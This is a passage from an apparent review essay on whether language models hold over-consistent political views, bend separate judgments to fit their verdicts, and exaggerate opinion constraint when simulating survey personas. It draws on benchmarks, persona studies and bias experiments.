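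This account fits the court cases well, but the bills less well. The researchers describe the models as "essentially split 50/50" on both, yet 79% on bills is close to the 82% on the survey. If the political direction of bills is hard to see, the models should have been much less consistent on them.

The cases also differ from the survey because they depend on points of law. A model that judged each case on its legal merits could easily side with liberals in one and conservatives in the next. Ordinary voters might do the same, but they answered only the survey, so we don't know how consistent they would have been on the cases. A better test would present the same case with and without cues about which side favors which outcome. If models follow these cues, their decisions should become more partisan when the cues are present.

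### Questions that divide people on the same side

Another way to test for cue-following is to ask about issues on which the usual liberal or conservative package of views gives no clear answer. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) collects questions that often divide people in the same political camp and for which both answers are normal policy somewhere. For example, Germany has closed its nuclear power stations, while France still runs them. Sex work is legal and regulated in Germany and New Zealand, but Sweden criminalizes buying it.

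Models answered on a five-point scale from support for one position to support for the other. They could choose the middle to express indifference, but they couldn't support both positions. Both large and small models rarely gave neutral answers, and their answers were often incoherent. We would expect this if much of their consistency on ordinary survey questions came from recognizing the party line.

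It doesn't prove that explanation, because voters may well be incoherent on such questions too. Nikolaev also found that different models agreed remarkably closely with one another on the issues where they took a stance. A party line can't easily explain that agreement, since the issues split both camps. The models may share sources of text or have had similar training, either of which can lead them to the same opinions without a left-right ideology.

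### How much depends on the wording

A measurement of consistency is only useful if the answers stay the same when the question is asked differently. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) raised this problem about earlier reports that models lean left, and designed tests based on voting-advice questionnaires from seven EU countries. They tested whether a model's stances stay the same when the prompt changes and whether it leans the same way across policies, and a model could do either without the other.

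Aldahoul and colleagues checked the first of these by changing the instructions. They compared the new answers with the originals using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Among models that did not refuse too often, kappa averaged 0.77 across three rewordings that kept the role of a voter, 0.72 when the researchers dropped the instruction to pretend, and 0.62 when they asked the model to answer as a language model.

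If a model answers all 46 questions and puts 82% of its answers on one side each time, a kappa of 0.77 means that it changes about three answers, and a kappa of 0.62 means that it changes about five. Changes of this size matter if they mostly go in one direction, because the median voter and the average model differ by about four answers. If the changes go both ways, a model can change several opinions and keep the same response variance.

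The models behind these averages also differed widely. GPT-4o's answers hardly changed when the researchers reworded the voter prompt (0.96) and remained fairly stable when it answered as a language model (0.82). For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.80 and 0.55. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave usable answers to 87% of the questions when the rewording kept the voter role, but to only 2% when the instruction to pretend was removed. The survey results for such a model describe an American voter it is playing, and we can learn little from them about what it would say on its own behalf. Aldahoul and colleagues accept this limit and call the patterns "role-conditioned behavioral regularities, not latent beliefs".

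Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that models' apparent preference for "yes" or "no" on moral questions comes from the format and doesn't reflect a change in moral judgment. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, question whether a model has one stable set of values, since the preferences it expresses change with the context in which people deploy it.

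Free-text answers avoid the forced choice, but someone has to decide what stance each one takes. Researchers often give this job to another language model, known as an LLM judge. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used three judges to study how the way prompts are written affects measured political stance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges reached 0.91 for responses to templated prompts and 0.82 for responses to model-written prompts. Agreement fell to 0.60 for templated prompts about Russia and Ukraine.

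Aldahoul and colleagues also took the opening questions from political conversations that Americans had held with older versions of ChatGPT and gave them to five other models. Three LLM judges then classified each response as liberal, conservative or neutral. Across 883 conversations, a majority of the judges rated between 64% and 80% of responses neutral, depending on the model. For all five models, the rest were more often liberal than conservative. The judges agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.38), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

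A model that looks strongly partisan when it has to answer in one word may take no side in most political conversations. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast took sides unusually often, with 20% of its responses classified as liberal and 13% as conservative. Its overall lean was small because it took strong positions in both directions, leaning conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice.

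### Does a stance survive the opposite framing?

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) is a harsher test than rewording a question, because its prompts assume a position, whereas a reworded question is usually still neutral about the answer. It uses about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. For example, one prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops are bad for workers overall, and the other asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development.

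An LLM judge rated the agreement between the two responses from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement). If a model refused both requests, the pair received a 2, and if it refused only one, the pair received a 0. The researchers then converted the average rating to a scale from 0 to 100.

Anthropic's Claude models scored between 55 and 69, and OpenAI's GPT models between 11 and 27. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model scored 43, and a version that reasons at length before answering scored 57. The one base model in the test scored 7, because it nearly always gave whatever explanation the prompt called for. The true differences are somewhat larger than these scores suggest, since the judge gave only 82 to pairs written to agree completely and 8 to pairs written to conflict.

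Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals. Claude Haiku 3.5 refused at least one prompt in about 46% of pairs, while GPT-4o almost never refused. But refusals can't explain most of the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If we remove every pair containing a refusal, Claude Haiku 3.5 still scores about 71 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 69. Some of the remaining gap comes from another kind of caution. In 15% of pairs, Sonnet 4 replied to both prompts that it lacked the information to answer, and the judge could count two such replies as agreement.

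GPT-4o scored 25 even though it was the most consistently liberal model in the survey. It gave nearly the same answers however the researchers phrased the voter prompt, but it would usually argue either side when a prompt attributed a belief to it. Its opinions did not necessarily change, since it may have interpreted a request to explain "why you believe" something as a request to argue for it. Still, a model's consistency on a questionnaire is a poor guide to the arguments it will give users.

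Models also scored higher on well-known controversies than on obscure ones. The trend appeared even in models that almost never refused, such as GPT-5's chat version, so caution about famous disputes doesn't explain it. Gupta and colleagues suspect that alignment training data concentrates on prominent issues. The trend also fits the idea that models are most consistent on disputes they recognize.

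### Consistent verdicts and one-sided arguments

A survey answer records only a model's position, so consistency across issues doesn't establish belief overkill. When GPT-4o gives a one-word answer supporting a ban on assault rifles, we can't tell whether it expects the ban to reduce murders or whether it thinks the ban would burden law-abiding owners.

The same conclusions can also have different causes. A model might give liberal answers on healthcare and government spending because it applies one value to both, because it repeats positions that often appear together in its training text, or because its developers rewarded similar answers. None of these requires the model to adjust its factual claims to fit its position on a policy. To detect that adjustment, researchers need the model's separate judgments about the policy's effects as well as its position.

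A consistency test can even favor one-sided responses. In Gupta and colleagues' example of a consistent model, which concerns sweatshops, one response dismisses the economic benefit because exploitation undermines it, and the other refuses to call sweatshops beneficial. In their example of an inconsistent model, the response against sweatshops acknowledges that they may provide some immediate income, and the response in favor acknowledges that working conditions are difficult. The inconsistent model reaches contradictory verdicts, but only its responses include a drawback to each position.

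## Do models make the people they imitate too consistent?

Researchers often tell a language model to answer a survey as a particular person, for example a 45-year-old white man who is a strong Republican. This is called persona prompting, and they use it to try out questionnaires or to estimate public opinion without interviewing anyone. It also shows which opinions a model has learned to combine in one person, whatever answers it gives without a persona.

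Persona prompting can separate a model's consistency from its liberal lean, which response variance can't do. When a model plays thousands of people, researchers can correlate the answers to two questions across those people. If the model makes everyone more liberal by the same amount, the averages change but the correlations do not. A high correlation means the model tends to give some imaginary people liberal answers to both questions and others conservative answers to both.

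Real people's opinions are correlated too. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) gives the example of conservatism, which is associated with opposition to legal abortion and skepticism about modern art. So we need to know whether these correlations are stronger among the people a model simulates than among real people.

### Comparisons with American surveys

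Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They gave the models personas with demographic traits and used 52 questions about attitudes.

They measured constraint in two ways. The first was the share of variation in the answers that lies along a single direction, the first principal component. This share would be large if we could predict most of someone's opinions from their position on a left-right scale. The second measure uses the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when no two answers are correlated and 0 when at least one answer can be calculated exactly from the others.

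Across the models, the personas showed substantially higher constraint than real people. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for the traits in the persona, constraint also fell much more for the models than for people. This suggests that a model bases most of a person's opinions on the description, whereas real people's opinions also go together for reasons that a short description leaves out. The models overstated the main direction of disagreement and missed secondary patterns.

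Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured how large the excess is in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They had three models answer as real respondents, described by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and then calculated how strongly the answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' healthcare, were correlated. The table shows each result divided by the figure for real people, so 1 means the personas matched them.

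| Model | Policy survey of online workers | General Social Survey | Survey on federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 1.73 | 2.36 | 1.58 |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | 2.80 | 3.23 | 2.04 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (OpenAI) | 4.65 | not tested | not tested |

Two separate samples of real people gave ratios between 0.98 and 1.08, so chance differences between samples can't explain these results. Party identification also accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers as in people's. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models, but it answered all the questions for a persona in one call and may have matched its later answers to its earlier ones.

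*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found a similar excess across four questionnaires. The median correlation between answers to different questions was 0.36 for models that generate text and 0.22 for 263 people. A single dimension accounted for 49% of the variation in the models' answers and 28% of the variation in the people's.

### Counting the dimensions of opinion

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) described 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 in each of 28 countries, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Each description gave the person's country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and the importance they attached to 21 values, such as following rules or caring for nature, but not their party or ideology. The models then answered 15 questions on subjects including immigration, climate change, religion and trust. Each question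 went in a separate call with no record of the other answers, so any consistency had to come from the description.

The researchers measured how many independent directions the answers varied in. To do this, they calculated the eigenvalues of the 15-by-15 table of correlations, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one independent direction. The participation ratio combines them into an effective number of dimensions:

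(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Suppose a survey has only three questions. If the answers are uncorrelated, all three eigenvalues are 1, and the participation ratio is 3²/(1 + 1 + 1) = 3. If every pair of answers is correlated at 0.5, the eigenvalues are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. They still add up to 3, but the sum of their squares is 4.5, so the participation ratio is 9/4.5 = 2. If the answers are perfectly correlated, the eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0, and the ratio is 1.

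With 15 questions, the highest possible value is 15. Real people scored 9.67, Gemini 5.03 and GPT-5-mini 5.31. The result barely changed when the researchers weighted the survey or left out people whose descriptions were missing information.

Suchecki and Florès also measured how much variation the description produces. They multiplied the share of the variation in the answers that the description predicts by the total variation relative to people's. For example, the description predicts 73% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, but those answers vary only about 62% as much as people's. Averaged over the questions, the description accounts for variation equal to 47% of the human total for GPT-5-mini and 62% for Gemini, compared with 19% for the real people.

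Florès founded a company that offers synthetic survey samples, though the findings mostly count against using such samples in place of individuals.

### Could errors in people's answers explain the gap?

The main objection to these comparisons is that people answer surveys carelessly. They misread questions, choose the wrong box or make up an opinion on the spot, and these random errors weaken correlations. Suppose the true correlation between two opinions is 0.5, and each question has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in the answers is genuine and the rest is error. The correlation in the survey will then be only 0.35. A model that makes fewer random errors could look more consistent than people even if it had learned the right links between opinions.

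Suchecki and Florès tested this objection for the share of variation that the description predicts. The survey asked each person only once, so they had to assume a reliability for the human answers. They estimated GPT-5-mini's reliability by giving it the same descriptions three times. The gap between people and GPT-5-mini would disappear only if human reliability were about 0.22, which is hard to believe because errors would then make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical answer.

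They didn't repeat the test for the participation ratio, which is more sensitive to error, but we can estimate how much error affects it. For n questions, the ratio equals n/(1 + (n − 1)q), where q is the average squared correlation between different questions. In the three-question example, q is 0.25, so the ratio is 3/1.5 = 2. The human score of 9.67 implies a typical correlation (the square root of q) of about 0.20, and the models' scores imply 0.38 and 0.36. If every question has the same reliability and the errors are independent, dividing the human correlations by that reliability removes the effect of the errors.

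| Assumed reliability of people's answers | Estimated dimensions without error |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.7 |
| 0.8 | 8.1 |
| 0.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 |

GPT-5-mini's answers also vary randomly, with an average reliability of 0.825. Correcting for this lowers its score from 5.3 to about 4.1. The gap would then close at a human reliability of about 0.45 for GPT-5-mini and 0.53 for Gemini, whose answers the researchers collected at a setting that minimizes randomness. Errors would have to make up roughly half of the variation in people's answers. That is still a lot, but it is much more plausible than three-quarters, so the European data alone don't rule out that noise explains a large part of the difference in dimensions.

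Bang and colleagues have better evidence, because most of the online workers in their policy survey answered the same questions again ten days later, which let the researchers compare the models' reliability directly with people's. They also adjusted the personas' answers to match the real distribution within each party on each question, which removes any exaggeration of the average gap between the parties. In the table, 1 again means the same as real people.

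| Persona | Reliability | Correlation across unrelated issues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary description | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Qwen, also told that people often hold mixed views | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| Qwen, ordinary description, made more consistent | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| Qwen, told about mixed views, made more consistent | 0.93 | 1.59 |
| Gemma, ordinary description | 0.98 | 2.03 |

Qwen's personas were about half as reliable as people, yet their opinions on unrelated issues were slightly more correlated than people's. If noise explained this difference, their opinions should have been less correlated. When the researchers made Qwen favor its most likely answers, its reliability rose almost to the human level and its correlations became 66% stronger than people's. Gemma matched human reliability without this change, and its correlations were twice as strong as people's.

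In the second row, telling Qwen that people hold mixed views brought its correlations close to the human level, but mainly by making its answers more random. Most of the excess correlation returned once the same personas had to answer consistently. A real person with mixed views might favor gun control and oppose a carbon tax, and would usually give the same answers ten days later.

### Playing a typical member of a group

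A second version of the objection is that a model gives the typical answer for a group, and typical answers are more consistent than individual ones. Suppose a model always gave the average Democrat's answer when playing a Democrat and the average Republican's answer when playing a Republican. It could be right about both averages, but its answers to any two questions that divide the parties would be perfectly correlated, even if most real Democrats and Republicans disagreed with their party on something.

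Suchecki and Florès found some evidence that models make the people they imitate too consistent. They used the human data to estimate the average answer for each description, then correlated it with people's and models' answers. The correlation was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, but only 0.44 for the real people. The models' answers correlated much less with those of the particular person described (0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini).

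Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reproduce the variation among people who fit the same description. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 descriptions, 70.5% of the pairs of answers for the same description were identical. The variation between attempts was 12% as large as the variation among real people that the description leaves unexplained. Some of that human variation must be error, and some must reflect experiences and opinions missing from the description. The survey can't separate the two because each person answered only once.

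But averaging can't be the whole explanation. A model that returned the true average for each description would produce only 0.19 of the variation found in people, which is the share the descriptions explain. The two models produced two to three times that much, so they also exaggerate the differences between kinds of people.

The models often exaggerate links that the meaning of the question suggests. The importance a person attached to equal treatment and opportunities accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about reducing income differences, but only 14% among real people, for whom country mattered more (36%). On whether children should learn obedience above all, the description produced more variation in either model's answers than there was in total among real people. The most important part of the description was how much the person valued following rules.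 These links are plausible but much weaker among real people. Many Europeans who care about equal treatment, for example, have doubts about redistribution.

Suchecki and Florès could help separate averaging from exaggeration by applying the participation ratio to their estimated human averages. If these also varied in about five dimensions, averaging would be enough to explain the models' low scores. A much higher number would mean the models had merged opinions that remain distinct even among typical members of different groups.

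Models can portray people with mixed views if the prompt specifies the mixture. Bang and colleagues gave each persona a level of interest in politics and a set of values. Personas without a high interest in politics also had some lasting departures from their usual politics. One strong Democrat, for example, was somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate change and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. With this information and the same kind of adjustments as before, Qwen's personas reached 95% of human reliability, and their correlations across unrelated issues were only 1.10 times as strong as people's. When the researchers removed the departures, the excess correlation returned. A model given only a short description seems to fill the gaps with the opinions that usually accompany it, although real people often have some opinions that don't fit.

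### Simulated users of social media

Imitations can also be less partisan than the people they imitate. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) studied 1,186 real users of X during the 2024 American presidential election. Six models replied to the same posts as these users. In one condition, the prompt gave only a score for the user's political leaning. In the other, it gave the user's name, biography and 30 past posts.

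An automatic classifier labeled every reply as pro-Republican, pro-Democratic or neutral. The researchers then scored how well each reply matched the user's leaning. For a Republican user, a pro-Republican reply scored 1, a neutral one 0.5 and a pro-Democratic one 0. The average measures how consistently a user's posts support their side, which is different from constraint. A user could score 1 by praising the same candidate every day without mentioning any policy.

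When the models were given only a user's political leaning, most of them made Republicans less consistent than real Republicans were. The exceptions were the larger Gemini and Mistral models. Adding the user's past posts to the prompt generally made the models more partisan. The share of DeepSeek's replies that matched a Republican user's side rose from about 45% to 95%. When it imitated neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

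Some of the added partisanship was caricature. When the prompt included past posts, the rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's posts as in real ones, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. The larger Gemini model matched users' politics most closely in this condition.

The low scores for simulated Republicans don't necessarily conflict with the surveys. The classifier counted a post as neutral unless it explicitly supported a party or candidate, so a mild reply lowered the score even if the model would have given that persona conservative answers on every issue. A model can easily avoid giving an opinion in a reply of at most 100 characters, but not when answering a survey question. Still, the results show that a party label alone doesn't always produce a caricature. In this experiment, the models exaggerated most when given more information about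 the person, the opposite of what one would expect if they exaggerated only to fill gaps.

### Stereotypes and a model's own arguments

Together, the surveys are good evidence that models have learned stereotypes of which opinions belong together, and that they exaggerate how strongly those opinions are linked among real people. Bang and colleagues note that models predict the links between pairs of attitudes in a population fairly well, so the stereotypes have some basis, and the error is often in the strength of a link rather than its direction.

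The training text may be partly responsible. Political scientists have long found that consistent views are most common among people who follow politics closely, and these people probably write a large share of the political text on the internet. If so, the training text underrepresents people with mixed or weakly connected opinions. None of these experiments varied the training text, so this explanation remains a guess.

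We also can't infer how a model judges a policy when it answers as itself from how it stereotypes other people's opinions. A novelist can write a character who always agrees with his party without sharing that habit. Like the voter survey, these surveys mostly asked for positions, so they are evidence about consistency across issues. Their closest evidence on belief overkill comes from questions on the same subject, where Bang and colleagues found correlations 1.2 to 2.4 times as strong as people's. But those questions did not separate beliefs about a policy's effects from the overall judgment of it.

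The stereotypes could still affect a model's own arguments. If a model has learned that supporters of a policy rarely admit its drawbacks, it may leave those drawbacks out once it starts defending the policy, even if nobody has asked it to play a role.

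## Do a model's judgments of separate arguments follow its overall verdict?

To find belief overkill in a model, researchers would have to change its verdict on a policy without telling it anything new about the policy's effects, then see whether its judgments of those effects changed too. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with a language model, either with Baron's invented candidates or with arguments about a single policy. Several studies are similar, but most change the prompt's text and record only the verdict.

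Suppose a user gives a model three arguments for a higher minimum wage, and the model then supports the increase. The model has followed its prompt, which may be reasonable if the arguments are good. Now suppose the model supports the increase because it has accepted a principle about fair pay, and it therefore lowers its estimate of how many jobs would be lost. Only this second kind of change is evidence of belief overkill, because the estimate moved toward the verdict although the model learned nothing about jobs.

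### Judging two candidates after choosing one

The closest experiment is about choosing between people. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models a choice between two candidates, each with three positive, three negative and three neutral traits. After choosing, the model interpreted both candidates' neutral traits, and GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 (negative) to 5 (positive). The researchers ran 50 rounds per model and shuffled the traits between the candidates each time.

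Each of the 19 models, on average, interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits negatively, while most interpreted the chosen candidate's as positive or roughly neutral. This looks like what Simon and colleagues found with students, who thought more highly of a private office after choosing the job that came with one.

But the traits may not have been perfectly neutral. If a model found one candidate's "neutral" traits slightly more attractive, and the positive and negative traits roughly balanced, it would tend to choose that candidate. Its later interpretations would then favor its choice even if it had not changed them to fit. Shuffling the traits doesn't solve this, because the model chooses after the shuffle. A better experiment would pick the winner at random, tell the model who had won, and have it judge the same trait under each outcome. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025),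 in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, created pairs of this kind, but used them as training examples to reduce the bias.

When asked to explain a candidate's traits after a decision, the models may also have responded as if asked to justify the decision. The bias grew when the prompt suggested that the model was in control, and small changes in wording, such as adding "to you", could greatly change its size.

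In a separate memory task, 17 models chose between options with ten features each, such as "very comfortable seats" or "unidentified rattling sound". They then matched each feature to an option, with the original lists still in the conversation. Most models favored the chosen option when assigning positive features. In the follow-up study, the gap between chosen and rejected options, where 0 means no bias, was 0.321 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.120 for GPT-4o, 0.070 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 0.057 for DeepSeek-R1.

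OpenAI's GPT models also tended to assign negative features to the option they had chosen. Belief overkill would lead them to assign those features to the rejected option, so part of GPT-4o-mini's large gap may come from a habit of assigning any feature, good or bad, to its choice. The interpretation task is therefore better evidence than the memory task that models distort their judgments to fit their verdicts, although it still needs the random assignment described above.

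### Rating a leader after writing about him

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard experiment on cognitive dissonance. People who write an essay against their own view often move toward the essay's position, especially if they believe they chose to write it. The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge to rate Putin's leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision.

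In the larger of their two experiments, with 900 runs, they either ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay or told it that it could choose but that one kind would be more useful. The table shows its average rating of Putin in standard deviations, with positive numbers more favorable.

| Essay | Ordered | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
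| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two Putin essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o had no choice and 2.32 when it did, so about three-quarters of the larger gap appeared without any choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this part may arise because a model tends to continue in the tone of the preceding text. They think the rest resembles human cognitive dissonance. To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it was free to choose, they had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, but controlling for quality did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice.

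In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first experiment three times. GPT-4o wrote the essay in some conditions, and the user supplied it in others. The ratings moved toward the essay's position whether or not GPT-4o had written it, even when the researchers put the whole exchange into a single message.

These repetitions did not vary the freedom to choose, so they don't explain the extra quarter. Cummins and colleagues point out that small changes in a prompt often affect models in ways that are hard to predict, and the two sets of instructions did differ. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues presented new data against the critique and said they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance.

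The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o changed its separate judgments to fit its overall view of Putin. Its answers to the four questions tended to move together, including the one about economic effectiveness, which is narrower than whether he is a good leader. But an essay praising Putin may well praise his economic record, and a higher rating for that record would then only repeat the essay. The researchers would have needed to ask about something the essay left out, as Liu and Ditto did with people when they followed a purely moral essay on the death penalty with questions about deterrence.

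### Sticking to an earlier answer

A model may also repeat an earlier answer simply because that answer is still in the conversation. To measure this, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then asked again, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

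Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the answer was visible and Gemma received either no advice or advice that agreed with it, Gemma never changed its answer. The effect of showing the answer largely disappeared when the researchers attributed it to another model, so Gemma was not copying whatever answer it saw.

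In the Putin experiment, by contrast, ratings shifted no matter who had written the essay. This may be because an essay contains arguments that can influence a rating regardless of their author, whereas a bare "b" gives only somebody's answer.

The latitude experiment involves only one judgment, so it can't show whether a verdict affects other judgments. It does show why a test of belief overkill has to control for repetition. Gemma could also give too much weight to advice that contradicted it, so the same model can stick too firmly to a verdict in one conversation and abandon it in the next, depending on whether anyone objects.

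### Confidence in an assigned side

People tend to pick the side of a debate they find stronger. Formal debates avoid this problem because the organizers assign the sides. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions in three rounds. After each speech, each model privately estimated its chance of winning.

| Opponent | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
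|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy of itself, after being told its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Two opponents' chances of winning have to add up to 100%, so their average confidence should be 50%. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended the debate putting their own chance of winning at 75% or higher. Human college debaters are overconfident too. Their average confidence was 65% in an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite.

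The models may have been overconfident partly because they had seen more speeches for their own side. Each model stated its chance of winning after writing its speech for the round but before reading its opponent's. At the opening it had seen one speech for its own side and none for the other, and at the closing it had seen three and two. This might help explain why confidence started above 50%, but it can't easily explain why confidence kept rising as the speeches became more evenly balanced.

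So an assigned side can influence a model's judgment even when the model has been told the correct answer. But the models judged only who would win, and a debater can expect to win while believing that her opponent is right about the policy's cost. Prasad and Nguyen could have tested for belief overkill by also asking each model privately how much the policy was likely to cost.

Models can produce good arguments for a position they don't hold. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), an LLM judge compared arguments that four models made for and against their own prior beliefs. It tended to rate the arguments against their beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. So a model that leaves out the other side's best points could probably have written them.

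### Arguments and emotions in the prompt

Several experiments give models arguments and measure their verdicts. The largest is Triedman and Shmatikov's *MILLSTONE* (2025), which covers 107 American controversies from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport. Nine models answered neutrally worded questions accompanied by no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mixture, or equal numbers for each side.

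When the prompt contained no arguments, models took the same side at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of model-issue pairs. But every model changed its stance on many issues when the prompt included arguments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83% of the time, but it refused much less often on such topics when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

*Echoes of Agreement* (2025) reports that models answered consistently when they saw only a claim, but agreed more after reading arguments for it and disagreed more after reading arguments against it.

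In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) gave five models 30 controversial questions with a total of 132 one-sentence arguments, all for one side. He presented the arguments either as a paragraph or as a dialogue, and in the dialogue version he told the model that it had already agreed with each one.

When asked directly whether it agreed with the viewpoint, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b originally agreed on 3% of the questions, compared with 40% after the paragraph was added and 57% with the dialogue. Mistral 7B's agreement rose more with the paragraph, from 3% to 57%, than with the dialogue, which raised it to 17%. A record of past agreement therefore helps with only some models.

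Cisneros-Velarde then replaced the arguments with ones about a different question. When these came from the same broad class, such as politics or religion, gpt-oss-120b showed almost none of the increase in agreement it had shown after the original dialogue. He concludes that the content of the arguments explains the change. This fits the results for the three largest models. But on this form of question, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B agreed with the viewpoint just as often after reading arguments about a different question from the same class. They agreed less often only when the arguments came from another class. These two small models seem to have responded to the arguments' general subject rather than to their bearing on the question.

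In all these studies the model followed its prompt. A good judge should change their verdict after reading new arguments, but would also allow for having heard only one side. The results still matter for the kind of self-deception Baron describes, because they suggest that a model that lists only a policy's benefits before reaching a verdict would probably favor the policy. They don't show that a favorable verdict makes the model list only benefits.

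Emotions in the prompt can also affect a verdict. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 everyday situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and added an emotion to each. For example, a parent who cut off a teenage daughter's internet access felt relief in one version and sadness in another. Seven models rated how acceptable the behavior was on a seven-point scale.

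Positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative emotions lowered them. Qwen-3-8B's ratings shifted the most, by 1.21 points up and 1.15 points down, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash shifted much less. In a second set of 1,008 claims about what someone deserved, the added emotions reversed the ranking of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. Human raters showed no such systematic shift.

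This resembles the affect heuristic, in which a general feeling about something influences separate judgments of its risks and benefits. But the models gave only one rating per situation, so there were no separate judgments to compare. An emotion can also be relevant information about a person. Remorse is a negative emotion, but it raised acceptability ratings, perhaps because it suggests that the person recognizes a mistake. A closer test would copy the study by Finucane and colleagues by giving a model a text about the safety record of nuclear power and then asking about nuclear power's benefits.

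### How to test for bent judgments directly

Asking a model why it reached a verdict wouldn't be enough. When models choose between options whose attributes vary by degrees, those attributes predict their choices well, but the attribute a model names as most important only partly matches the one that best predicts its choices. This gap between choices and explanations doesn't show that the verdict has changed any of the model's judgments, but it does mean that researchers should ask for estimates, which they can compare across conditions, instead of relying on the reasons a model gives.

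The death penalty would be a good first test case. Researchers could ask a model how executions affect the murder rate, how much a capital case costs compared with life imprisonment, and what share of victims' families say an execution helped them. The answers are logically independent, since a punishment can deter murder and be expensive, or comfort families without deterring anyone.

They would first ask each question many times, each time in a new conversation that doesn't mention a stance. In other conversations, they would tell the model that a coin toss had assigned it the view that execution is inherently right, or inherently wrong, whatever its consequences. The model would write a short defense of that view and then answer one of the three questions as accurately as it could. Without the coin toss, the model might take its assigned stance as a hint about the facts, as Liu and Ditto's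 readers may have done.

Researchers can ask a model two questions in separate conversations so that neither answer influences the other. They can't do this with people, who remember their previous answers. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this method to study medical diagnosis. In one conversation they asked for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in another they asked for a decision.

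The prompt format has to be the same in every condition, because it can change ratings by itself. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), models rated how gains and losses from £0.20 to £12 would feel. When two of the models rated each amount in a separate prompt, they rated small amounts almost as extremely as large ones. When they rated all the amounts together, the ratings were nearly proportional to the money. Showing a model its own previous ratings gave results between these two. If researchers collected estimates without a stance one at a time and estimates with a stance in a list, they could easily mistake the effect of the format for belief overkill.

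### Measuring the size of the effect

The feedback in the two-argument example gives a natural measure. There, a person's judgment of an argument was a = e + kv, where e is what the evidence supports, v is the verdict and k is the strength of the verdict's influence. If the researchers set the verdict to 1 for supporters and −1 for opponents, the evidence cancels out when they subtract one judgment from the other:

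k = (supporter's judgment − opponent's judgment)/2

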